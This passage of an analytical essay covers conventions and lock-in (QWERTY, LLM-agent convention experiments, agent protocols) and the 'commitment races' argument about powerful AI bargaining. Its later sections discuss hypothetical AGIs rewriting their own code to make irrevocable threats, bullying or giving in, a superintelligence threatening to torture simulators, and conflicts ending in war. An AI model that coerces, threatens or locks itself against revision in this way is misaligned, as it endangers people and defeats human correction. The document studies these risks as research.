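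The real loss from leaving a bad convention is therefore *k* + (1 − *s*)(4 − *k*). The second term is the gain from switching that the agents can expect to miss by failing to coordinate. With *k* at 1 and *s* at a half, the real loss is 2.5, which is above the threshold of 2. This still makes early commitment look better than it is, because it assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, when an agent that switches while the other stays ends up with −1.

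The chance of switching together falls quickly as a group grows. Suppose ten agents use A, the new convention works only if all ten adopt it, and an agent that stays on A gets 6 whatever the rest do. With *k* at 1, an agent should switch only if it is at least 70 per cent sure that all nine others will. If it thinks they decide independently, it must be 96 per cent sure that each one will switch.

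Waiting helps only if the agents learn something in the meantime, and the faults of some conventions appear only after many people have used them for a while. In that case, the agents would learn more from a small trial than from a delay.

### The dispute over QWERTY

All this shows that a group can get stuck on a bad convention, but not how often it happens. Economists have debated that question mostly through the example of keyboard layouts.

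In "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY became the standard keyboard layout through early accidents. Its designers had arranged the letters partly to stop the typebars of early machines from jamming. Typists then learnt the layout that offices used, which gave offices a reason to keep buying QWERTY machines. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s which suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days, so typists may have spent decades using a worse layout.

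Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. Dvorak, then a naval officer, had apparently run the Navy's tests himself, and the tests measured the progress of the two groups of typists in different ways. In a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, Earle Strong retrained ten typists on the Dvorak layout. They needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to recover their old speed. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then had further training, the QWERTY typists improved more. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias. Later work on how people type put the Dvorak layout's advantage at only about 5 per cent.

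Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument here. A gain of a few per cent might not make up for a month of slower typing. QWERTY also doesn't look much like a coordination problem today, since anyone can change the layout on their own computer without waiting for others. Few people do, which suggests that the main obstacle is the effort of relearning.

Videotape is the other famous case. IIASA, the research institute near Vienna that published Arthur's 1983 paper, still presents VHS as having beaten the technologically better Beta. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that VHS tapes could hold a whole film when Beta's could not, which mattered more to many buyers. Beta had also reached the market first, but its early start did not lock buyers in.

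"Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History" (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) divides the claim that history matters into three degrees. The timing example can illustrate each one.

- **First degree.** An early choice decides the outcome, but nobody loses by it. Driving on the left is an example.
- **Second degree.** The agents come to regret the choice, but they could not have done better with what they knew. This would be the case if they had committed to A when waiting would have cost more than 2, and then found that leaving would cost more than the 4 they stood to gain.
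- **Third degree.** A better outcome was available and people could have known it. The agents commit to A although waiting would cost only 1, or they stay on A although someone could organise a joint switch for a cost of 1 each.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only third-degree cases count as economic failures, and that nobody had produced a convincing one. They expected such cases to be rare because whoever fixes one can profit. For example, a firm that owned format B could pay companies to switch to it and recover the money later.

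Farrell and Klemperer are less optimistic. They accept that firms often compete hard for early customers, and that this competition works well in the simplest models. But they argue that in practice buyers tend to expect the established firm to keep winning, so it has little reason to offer better terms. They conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often. They also say that lock-in is "seldom absolute", which is consistent with both views.

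The third-degree test is also hard to meet, because a case counts as second degree if nobody could have organised a switch, however large the loss. The dispute is then about which remedies were feasible, and the answer probably differs between conventions that somebody owns and those that nobody owns. No firm stood to profit from moving the companies in the exchange to B.

### Conventions among language models

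In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied how groups of language-model agents form their own conventions. Most of their tests used groups of 24 agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its own last five interactions, and the instructions did not mention a larger group.

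With all four models the researchers tested, the agents settled on a single shared letter from a list of ten. Three of the models took about 15 rounds, where a round is as many interactions as there are agents. The researchers tried groups of up to 200 agents with one of the models, and these also converged.

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others. Agents choosing between Q and M showed no reliable preference in their first choices. Yet groups settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bias came from how the models reacted to their histories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed which convention the group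 would adopt.

This differs from Arthur's model, in which chance decides. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, ran much larger simulations using choice probabilities taken from the language models. In small groups, early luck often decided the outcome. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the language model and the words. The convention in a large enough group may therefore be predictable, but it comes from a quirk of the language model, not from which option is better.

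### How many committed agents it takes to change a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups held to their letter. They started with a group in full agreement and replaced some of its members with agents unconditionally committed to the other letter. These agents lost points in almost every interaction until others joined them. The table shows how many were needed to convert the whole group. "Strong" is the letter that groups usually settled on when they started without a convention.

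| Model | Group size | To overturn the strong letter | To overturn the weak letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold of zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weak letter by themselves. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

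A committed minority can be enough to change a group's convention. Suppose every ordinary agent copies whatever most of its last five partners chose. If a quarter of a large group is committed to a new letter, about 10 per cent of the others will have met it at least three times in five, and they switch. That makes the new letter more common, so more agents meet it and switch, until everyone has changed. Under this rule, the spread stalls unless at least about 17 per cent of the group is committed.

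Commitment can therefore undo a convention as well as create one, and it can be used to attack a good one. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured thresholds for many pairs of conventions with four small open models. In one pair, with a DeepSeek model, committing 3 per cent of the group was enough to move everyone from the first convention to the second, but moving them back took more than 63 per cent. A group can therefore fall into a convention easily and find it very hard to leave. Moving the group to a third convention first sometimes avoided a high threshold, but fewer than 10 per cent of such detours reduced the total commitment needed.

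A convention can persist after the committed agents who established it leave. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed agents the opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions they supported. With one pair of opinions, they added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, and the group kept its new majority after the stubborn agents left. With another pair, on energy policy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The agents earned nothing for agreeing, so this was conformity and not a coordination game. But it suggests that a temporary commitment can have a permanent effect, in which case putting an expiry date on the commitment would not remove the resulting convention.

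None of these experiments shows a group of models stuck with a convention that has a lower payoff. Q and M had equal payoffs, and Flint Ashery and colleagues left unequal payoffs for later work. The models are also old or small by late 2026 standards, and each Llama 3 threshold is based on only three runs. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes social simulations with language models as still unreliable.

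In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised the more basic objection that the agents might simply have been reproducing research from their training data. When they described the letter game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models had mistaken it for a two-player game. If each pair had stuck to its first success, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Agents following that strategy also would not have given up an established letter under pressure from a minority.

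The reply is persuasive on the group-level results. The dispute also matters less than it seems for predicting how deployed agents will behave, because those agents will have read the same research.

### Conventions that nobody chose

An agent can also bring a convention from training. The clearest example is the driving simulations by Hammond and colleagues, in which two fine-tuned models had learnt to move to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. The true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 per cent for the unmodified models and from 62 to 88 per cent for the fine-tuned ones. These ranges are wide because each condition had only 40 simulations, but they are far apart.

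A trained-in convention works like a commitment that nobody decided to make. The model will not readily depart from it, and changing it may mean training the model again. But the other agent cannot see the convention, whereas it can see a deposit and know what to expect. These two models were therefore as rigid as committed agents, but neither could predict what the other would do. Either convention would have worked if both models had learnt it.

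The companies that deploy such models may not know which conventions the models follow. Nobody is likely to test for a convention that causes trouble only when the model meets an agent with a different one. Two copies of the same model will always follow the same convention, so a developer that tests a model only against copies of itself will not find the problem.

Training does not always make agents so inflexible. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Raphael Köster and others, in which agents that kept learning as they interacted could establish a convention and later switch to another, even when the new one suited them less. An easier remedy for deployed models may be to tell them which country's rules apply, since language models can often follow an instruction that conflicts with what they learned in training. It is unclear whether they would do so reliably with a vehicle approaching.

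### Standards for communication between agents

Real AI agents now face a problem like the format agents'. They need shared ways to use software and to talk to one another, and companies have been settling on them quickly. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, defines how an AI application connects to outside tools and data, so that the maker of a calendar or a database can write one connector instead of one for each AI product. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), announced in April 2025, lets an agent publish a description of what it can do and take on tasks from other companies' agents.

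MCP has increasing returns, as in Arthur's model. Every new connector makes it more useful to AI applications, and every application that supports it gives toolmakers a reason to write another connector. OpenAI adopted it within five months, although a rival had created it. A newcomer with a slightly better protocol would have to persuade both toolmakers and application developers to switch.

But much about these protocols is still easy to change. When an MCP application connects to a tool, the two first agree on which version of the protocol to use, so one side can upgrade without losing contact with everyone else. An agent that switched alone in the timing example got 0, but a side that upgrades alone here usually keeps what it had, provided it still supports the other side's version. In March 2025 the developers added a standard way to check who was connecting, which the first version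 lacked. In the same release they allowed applications to send requests in batches, then dropped the feature three months later.

Agents can also run more than one protocol, or use a translator between them. MCP and A2A mostly do different jobs, so a company can use both. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol overlapped with A2A, and in August 2025 its developers agreed to merge the two projects. By then Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, and Anthropic placed MCP under the same foundation that December. A neutral owner cannot easily raise prices on locked-in users, and it gives them somewhere to agree on a joint change.

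In October 2026, MCP is not quite two years old and A2A is about eighteen months old. The decision to connect agents to tools through MCP is probably the hardest part to reverse, because thousands of separate connectors depend on it. The details of each version are much easier to change. There is no good evidence that either protocol is the wrong choice, so at most they show how lock-in could develop. The greater danger may be old connectors that nobody maintains, because applications that still use them must keep supporting old versions, along with any security flaws.

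Neither protocol settles what agents should do once they are connected. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents communicating in ordinary language still need to connect words to actions in the same way. Two format agents could exchange flawless A2A messages and still write files in different formats, because the protocol does not specify which format to use or which agent should give way. It does provide a channel for one agent to announce its choice before the other writes. Conventions for using that channel are still forming, and some will probably come from the models' training before anyone has compared the alternatives.

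## The argument that AI systems would race to commit

Each format agent gains a point by leading, which may push it to commit before it knows enough to choose well. Some AI safety researchers worry that far more powerful systems would face the same pressure with much more at stake. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) set out the version of this argument that later writers mostly respond to.

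He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and in particular about AGI that can rewrite its own code. He assumes these systems are consequentialists in a narrow sense. They choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about, so when threatened, such an agent considers only what will happen if it refuses. The argument has four steps.

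1. A consequentialist gives way to any commitment it has learned of, provided that giving way has better consequences than resisting.
2. Each agent therefore gains by committing before the others have settled on what they will do.
3. This leads each agent to commit sooner than would be best for them collectively, when it still knows too little.
4. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other will sometimes make incompatible commitments, which could be disastrous for all of them.

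Kokotajlo called such agents both bullies and cowards, because they make threats or give in whenever doing so benefits them. He held these views tentatively. He said the stakes were high enough to justify much more thought, but did not claim that disaster was the default outcome.

He compares the third step to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot. Suppose two AI systems have six days to settle a deal. The deal is worth 10 on the first day and 2 more on each later day, because they keep learning how to make better use of it. One system can bind itself on days 1, 3 and 5, and the other on days 2 and 4. Whichever binds itself first gets 70 per cent, and the other accepts the rest. If neither has bound itself by day 6, they split the 20 equally.

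On day 5, the first system can get 12.6 by binding itself, instead of waiting for 10. The second system can predict this, so on day 4 it would rather bind itself and get 11.2 than be left with 5.4. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the first system binds itself on day 1. It gets 7 and the other gets 3, although each would have got 10 if both had waited.

The systems would race only if each expects the other to race. If the first system waits on day 1, it gets 3.6 if the second binds itself on day 2, and can take 9.8 on day 3 if the second does not. Waiting is therefore better than taking 7 immediately if the first system thinks the second is less than 45 per cent likely to bind itself.

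### What it means to be first

In Kokotajlo's argument, which agent is first depends on what the agents have learned about each other, not on which acts earlier. Suppose the second format agent posts a deposit on B on Monday, and the first, which has not read its messages, posts one on A on Tuesday. The second agent gains nothing from being a day earlier, because the first did not know about its deposit. Now suppose the first agent is not running yet, but its owner has published its code. The second agent reads the code and predicts that the first will write A whatever happens, so it gives way and writes A too, even though the first has not done anything yet.

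Knowledge can therefore be a handicap. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), illustrates this with a story. A peaceful civilisation simulates a hostile superintelligence out of curiosity. The superintelligence addresses whoever is running the simulation, threatening to simulate them in return and to torture them unless they make paperclips for it. The civilisation would have been safer if it had bound itself to resist threats before running the simulation.

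The story is an example of acausal bargaining, in which agents that may never communicate predict each other and act on their predictions. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit would be greatest in such bargaining. An agent cannot bluff others that can in effect read its thoughts, and the longer it thinks about them, the more likely it is to discover a commitment it would have to give way to. Whether acausal bargaining will ever matter is disputed, but the same logic applies to ordinary negotiators. Schelling's negotiator, for example, benefited from being unable to receive messages.

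### Two standards of fairness

Kokotajlo's main example of a collision involves two AGIs that are not greedy. They think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. Both count demanding more than a fair share as bullying, but one measures fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

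Both solutions are formulas for dividing the gains from a deal. The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, measured from what they would get without a deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the best deal that gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The two formulas give the same result when both sides have the same opportunities, but can differ otherwise.

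Suppose war leaves both agents with 0 and the best available deals lie on the frontier *u*₂ = 1 − *u*₁², where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the agents' payoffs. Each agent could get at most 1, which would leave the other with 0.

The Nash solution maximises *u*₁(1 − *u*₁²). Its slope, 1 − 3*u*₁², is zero when *u*₁ is 1/√3, or about 0.58, which leaves about 0.67 for the second agent. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents equal payoffs because they have the same maximum. Solving *u* = 1 − *u*² gives about 0.62 each.

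| Outcome | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| War | 0 | 0 |

If the first agent uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it refuses anything below 0.62, so the second agent can get at most 0.62. If the second uses the Nash solution, it refuses anything below 0.67. No deal satisfies both, so they fight, although each would prefer either solution to war. They clash only when each uses the solution that gives it more. If they swapped solutions, the first would accept 0.58 and the second 0.62, and a deal could give them slightly more than that.

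The first agent's commitment is a poor gamble if the aim is to win a larger share. It risks 0.58 to gain 0.04, which is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 93 per cent sure that the other will accept. The commitment makes more sense as a defence against much larger demands, in which case the war is an unintended side effect. If both agents had adopted the same solution before binding themselves, neither would have seen the other as a bully.

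A shared standard would not be enough to stop agents from racing for the larger share. Even if both know that the Nash solution is the accepted standard, an agent that cares only about its own payoff can still bind itself to demanding 0.8, which leaves 0.36 for the other. If the other agent also cares only about its own payoff and has not yet bound itself, it does better by accepting than by fighting. An outside observer can find it hard to distinguish such a race from a clash of standards, because an agent may have adopted its standard to get a larger share.

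The agents would also have agreed and avoided the war if each had been willing to accept up to 4 per cent less than its standard. But if others know that an agent will accept 4 per cent less, they have a reason to offer it that much less.

### Whether agents have to give way

An agent can escape the first step of the argument by refusing to let others exploit it, even if it sometimes ends up with less as a result. Suppose two agents are dividing 10. One binds itself to demanding 6, and the other considers 5 fair. The second agent can accept the remaining 4 with probability 5/6, so that demanding 6 earns no more on average than demanding 5. It can respond to larger demands in the same way.

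| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Responder's average | Responder's payoff if it always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 1 |

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls this approach the Fair Policy and names the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as one supporter. An agent that follows it is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, because once the demand arrives, the agent would get more by accepting it. The objection therefore shows that some agents could avoid the race, but not that the AI systems people build will avoid it.

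Proportionate refusal would also make a clash of standards much less dangerous. In the bargaining example, suppose the second agent demands 0.67 and the first thinks the second should get only 0.62. If the first accepts with a probability of 0.62/0.67, or about 93 per cent, the second gains nothing by demanding the extra 0.05. The chance of war falls from 100 per cent under the original commitments to about 7 per cent.

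But at the refusal rates in the table, the demander gets exactly as much on average from an aggressive demand as from a fair one, so it gets more from aggressive demands if even a few other agents always give way. The responder can counter this by refusing more often. If it refuses often enough to cut the average return on a demand for 8 to 4.5, that demand is better than a fair one only when more than one in seven of the agents the demander might meet always give way. The extra refusals also lower the responder's own average return from 1.25 to about 1.13.

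DiGiovanni's more basic objection is that the policy deters only agents that take it into account. An agent already committed to demanding 6 will demand 6 anyway, and the deal will then fail a sixth of the time. An agent following the Fair Policy does not adjust its idea of fairness to suit others, because they could exploit an agent that did. Others may refuse to adjust to the Fair Policy for the same reason.

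The policy solves the whole problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or the rest adapt to it. DiGiovanni finds neither plausible, but he expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them. That makes races less likely, but it doesn't help an agent that encounters one of the exceptions.

Giving way also matters only if the parties need to bargain. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* points out that a superintelligence that can take what it wants has no reason to negotiate for a share. The argument therefore applies better to a world with several systems of roughly comparable power than to one with a single dominant system.

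### Binding that others can check

The second step assumes that AI systems can make commitments that are hard to undo and that others can verify. Kokotajlo expects AGI to do both more easily than people, who can rarely make a lifelong resolution stick at will. A program could do so by altering its own code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to carry out the threat.

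Agents have no reason to race to make commitments that nobody else can verify, but a collision requires only that the commitments be hard to undo. An agent that binds itself irrevocably, wrongly believing that others can see the commitment, takes on the danger without the benefit, like the owners of the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. The others may also choose not to look, like a driver in chicken who wears a blindfold.

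Systems that learn from data are particularly hard to check. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Torges notes that the bargaining rules of such systems may be only implicit in what they have learned. A company could publish an entire model without anyone being able to tell which offers the model would refuse. DiGiovanni adds that some useful commitments are even harder to verify, because an agent must show how it would have behaved if it had believed something else.

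Commitments made by simpler components may be easier to verify. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to auditable instructions. The agenda treats such devices as an opportunity for cooperation, but warns that they could also let several parties lock in incompatible demands. The format agents' deposits are similarly easy to verify, since nobody has to understand an agent's reasoning to see that a third party holds its money. This premise therefore seems reasonable for narrow commitments that outside institutions enforce, but it is much more speculative for an AI that permanently rewrites its own motives and proves to others that it has done so.

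Agents can also acquire rigid bargaining habits without deciding to commit. Torges suggests that a system could learn to refuse unfair offers because doing so was useful during training, or because it imitated people who refuse them. Two such systems could collide even if neither had raced to commit.

### Whether capable agents would see the collision coming

Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that an AGI would not be stupid enough to make such dangerous commitments. He replies that the incentive to commit applies from the start, when the system may still lack the relevant wisdom. A system could eventually understand bargaining better than any person and still have to honour a commitment it made before it had that understanding.

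*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents need not hurry to commit. An agent only has to bind itself before it learns what the others have committed to, and it can put off learning this while it thinks. It can also choose a commitment that limits the damage if the two sides' demands overlap. In the post's example, two agents divide a pie without seeing each other's demands, and each demands 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, then destroys a further half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51.

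If each ends up with a share *x*, then *x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*), so *x* = 47. Because their demands overlap, each agent gets 3 points less than in an even split, which is still much better than war. More generally, if both demand *d* per cent, each is left with 200 − 3*d*, so the rule works well only when the agents nearly agree. Demands of 55 leave each with 35, demands of 60 leave each with 20, and demands of two-thirds leave both with nothing.

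The post's author soon became less confident. One worry was that an agent thinking about what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other agent accurately enough to be influenced by its threats. Another was that always standing firm had a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might do better by making an exception for opponents that committed without knowing about the exception. Giving way to them would avoid a fight without encouraging threats, since they could not have been counting on it. But if many agents reason like this, committing early and in ignorance becomes a winning strategy again. The author now claims only that graded penalties can stop a small overlap from escalating.

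Yudkowsky has proposed another graded method, which DiGiovanni discusses. Each side starts from the outcome it considers fair and prepares a series of fallback offers. Each fallback is worse for the side offering it and slightly worse for the other side too, so neither side gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness. If the two sides' standards are not too far apart, they reach a deal that wastes some value but avoids a fight.

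DiGiovanni objects that some agents would refuse to take part. An agent may be confident that its opponent will back down if the alternative is war. Agreeing to the fallback method makes disagreement less harmful to the opponent, which may then demand more. The confident agent therefore prefers to leave the danger of war in place. The opponent could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the fallback.

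An agent may also foresee a collision and decide to accept the risk. Suppose it can either demand 80 out of 100 or settle for 50, and war would leave both sides with nothing. The demand is worth making if the chance that the other side will give way is more than 62.5 per cent. If each side would lose 100 in a war, the chance must be above 83 per cent. Two agents that both put this chance at 90 per cent will both make the demand and end up at war, even though each knew this could happen. DiGiovanni stresses this difference between a strategy that turns out well and one that looks best given what an agent knows when it chooses.

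Greater intelligence would not necessarily lead every agent to bargain the same way, which limits how much it would help. The best way to bargain, unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, depends on whom an agent expects to meet. Two systems trained against different opponents could each have learned an effective approach and still be unable to agree with each other.

Some decision theorists hope that an updateless agent could avoid the race. Such an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning certain facts, even if those facts now favour a different choice. It need not commit early, because it can work out later what it would have wanted to commit to. The open-minded version, from the 2023 post "Open-minded updatelessness", lets the agent use ideas that its earlier self had not thought of. According to DiGiovanni, this would prevent a clash caused only by an agent's failure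 to consider another impartial bargaining solution. It could therefore have prevented the clash between Kokotajlo's two AGIs, provided that neither had already bound itself irrevocably.

Updatelessness does not remove the race for a larger share. If two updateless agents both disregard what they know of each other's demands, they are again playing a simultaneous game of chicken, and they may have started with different beliefs about who would swerve. An agent's updatelessness can also influence others only if they believe the agent is updateless. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, suggests that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments. They would miscoordinate more often and could keep acting on early beliefs that they should have revised.

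Foresight is therefore a better safeguard against careless commitments than against deliberate gambles. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are overstated.

### How far reputation restrains threats

Kokotajlo accepts that reputation keeps most threats in check in everyday life. Even an agent that thinks only of consequences will not give its lunch money to a bully if that invites more bullying. Suppose the bully demands money worth 3 points to the agent and will do 20 points of harm if the agent refuses. If the bully's demand is the only one the agent will ever face, it should pay. If paying would lead to ten more demands of the same size, the agent would lose 33 points by paying them all and 20 by refusing the first, so it should refuse, assuming that one refusal ends the matter.

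This restraint weakens when the threatened harm is very large or when the agent expects few later encounters. In the example, a threat of 40 points of harm would be enough to make the agent give in all eleven times. Kokotajlo thinks both conditions could apply to AGI, and that some AGIs might also be hard to retaliate against.

Repeated encounters do not guarantee fair outcomes either. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones. A reputation for carrying out threats can be as valuable as a reputation for resisting them, so expecting many future encounters may make an agent more stubborn.

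Kokotajlo argues that people still resort to brutal threats and costly fights, especially where there is no government. This is his answer to the objection that AI systems might rarely settle disputes this way, since people today rarely do. Courts and police probably deserve much of the credit for people's restraint elsewhere. They also restrain the companies that deploy AI agents now, since a court can cancel a contract or order a company to change its software. The argument that AI systems would race to commit is stronger for systems acting on behalf of rival states, or for systems that no authority can control.

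### Why developers may need to agree beforehand

Developers could try to prevent their AI systems from entering negotiations with incompatible standards. Torges argues that it is not enough for each system to do what its owner wants. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to one in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Torges describes two kinds of incompatibility that could survive even among very intelligent systems. The systems may have different standards, as in Kokotajlo's example, or they may start with different beliefs about each other. For instance, one system may believe that its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff. Such beliefs could come from incidental features of training, and later evidence may not correct them, because a system rarely sees what its opponent would have done in other circumstances.

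If the systems negotiated over which standard to use, they would face the same problem again, because each standard favours one of them. They might also disagree about how to settle that dispute. Torges allows that reasonable systems might talk and find something they can both accept, but he doubts that anyone can count on training to produce such systems.

Developers may find it easier to agree because they know less about who would gain. Suppose a developer choosing between the two bargaining solutions has no idea whether its system will be in the first agent's position or the second's. It expects an average of 0.622 under the Nash solution and 0.618 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. That difference is negligible compared with the loss from a war, so the developer should care far more about choosing the same solution as its rival than about which one they choose.

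Torges considers two kinds of agreement. Developers could build separate systems with compatible features, for example by using similar rewards and training environments, or by giving the same instructions to the people who rate the systems' behaviour. Or they could build one system together, so that there would be no rival systems to bargain. Torges thinks a joint system would probably be better for the world, especially in a close race, but it would be difficult to run, and developers would have to agree on whose goals it should serve. He finds weak reasons to expect developers to prefer compatible systems, partly because that agreement largely enforces itself, since a developer that departs from a standard its rivals have adopted also harms itself.

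Even this agreement could fail. Torges models the developers' choice as a battle of the sexes, so they face the same difficulty as the format agents. When one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its choice, but in a close race each may fix its choice before seeing what the others have done. Agreement is therefore most likely when one developer has a clear lead, which is also when it matters least, because that developer may never face a rival of comparable power.

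One of Torges's proposals is for regulators to require each new system to pass tests against existing ones before release. Later developers would then have to make their systems compatible with earlier ones, which would prevent many clashes. But whoever released first would set the standard for everyone else, so the rule could push developers into a commitment race of their own, with each trying to release sooner.

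### Evidence from people and trained agents

Differences in bargaining standards are well documented among people. Torges cites a 2005 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students were usually between 42 and 48 per cent, while averages across 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Someone who learned to bargain in one of these societies could easily misjudge what a person from another would accept.

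It is less clear that such differences cause bargaining to fail. According to a 2011 review that Torges quotes, most studies found that people cooperated less across cultures than within their own. He considers this weak evidence, because people may simply distrust strangers.

Torges cites 2021 experiments by Julian Stastny and colleagues as a case in which agents trained by the same procedure ended up with incompatible decision rules because of random differences in how they started. This supports the worry that separately trained systems could clash even if their developers used identical methods. However, the agents acquired their rules through training, so the result is not evidence that agents hurry to commit.

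None of the language-model simulations by Hammond and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Payne let agents with conflicting demands decide how early to commit, so they do not show whether current systems would race. Kokotajlo, DiGiovanni and Torges rely mainly on game theory and analogy, and none of them reports a commitment race between working AI systems.

Researchers could test for a race directly by giving two agents a choice between committing immediately and first learning something useful about the deal. They could then vary whether each agent could see the other's commitment. If agents committed immediately more often when their commitments were visible, that would be good evidence of a race. A high rate of collisions would be weaker evidence, because agents with incompatible standards can collide however long they wait.

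## Conditional and revisable commitments

The deposits that collided in the format game were unconditional and permanent. A better-designed commitment could be conditional, so that an agent's action depends on what the others do or have committed to, or revisable, so that the agent can back out.

### When neither agent came first

Suppose each format agent commits to the rule "I will write my preferred format unless you committed before me, in which case I will write yours." If the second agent sees the first's commitment before posting its own, it uses the first agent's format and the merge works. If both agents post before seeing the other's commitment, each finds no earlier commitment and writes its own preferred format.

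If each agent posts its commitment at a random moment within an hour, and each post takes six minutes to reach the other agent, the commitments cross 19 per cent of the time. But the rule rewards whoever posts first, so both agents have reason to post as soon as the hour begins, and then their commitments are almost certain to collide.

An exception for clashes doesn't solve the problem. If both agents promise to give way when their commitments conflict, the first writes B, the second writes A, and the files mismatch again. If only one makes the promise, the other can take advantage of it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could agree to drop its demand if it discovered a conflicting one. But each may leave this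 exception out because a rival who knew about it might demand more.

Conditional commitments can also fail to produce any action. If two agents each commit to writing whichever format the other commits to, neither rule determines which format to write.

### Programs that read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004) is one way to make such rules precise. Each player hands its decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*).

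Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submits a different program meets defection and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

Comparing text is fragile, because an extra space in one program would make both defect. FairBot, a program that Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, instead looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable,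 then it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would make both cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

Oesterheld's 2019 solution needs no proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but every level has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating. If ε is 1 per cent, the chain ends after 100 levels on average. Each level then copies the cooperation of the level below it, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gets 4 when the other cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε, or 1.03. This would exceed the 3 from mutual cooperation only if ε were above two-thirds.

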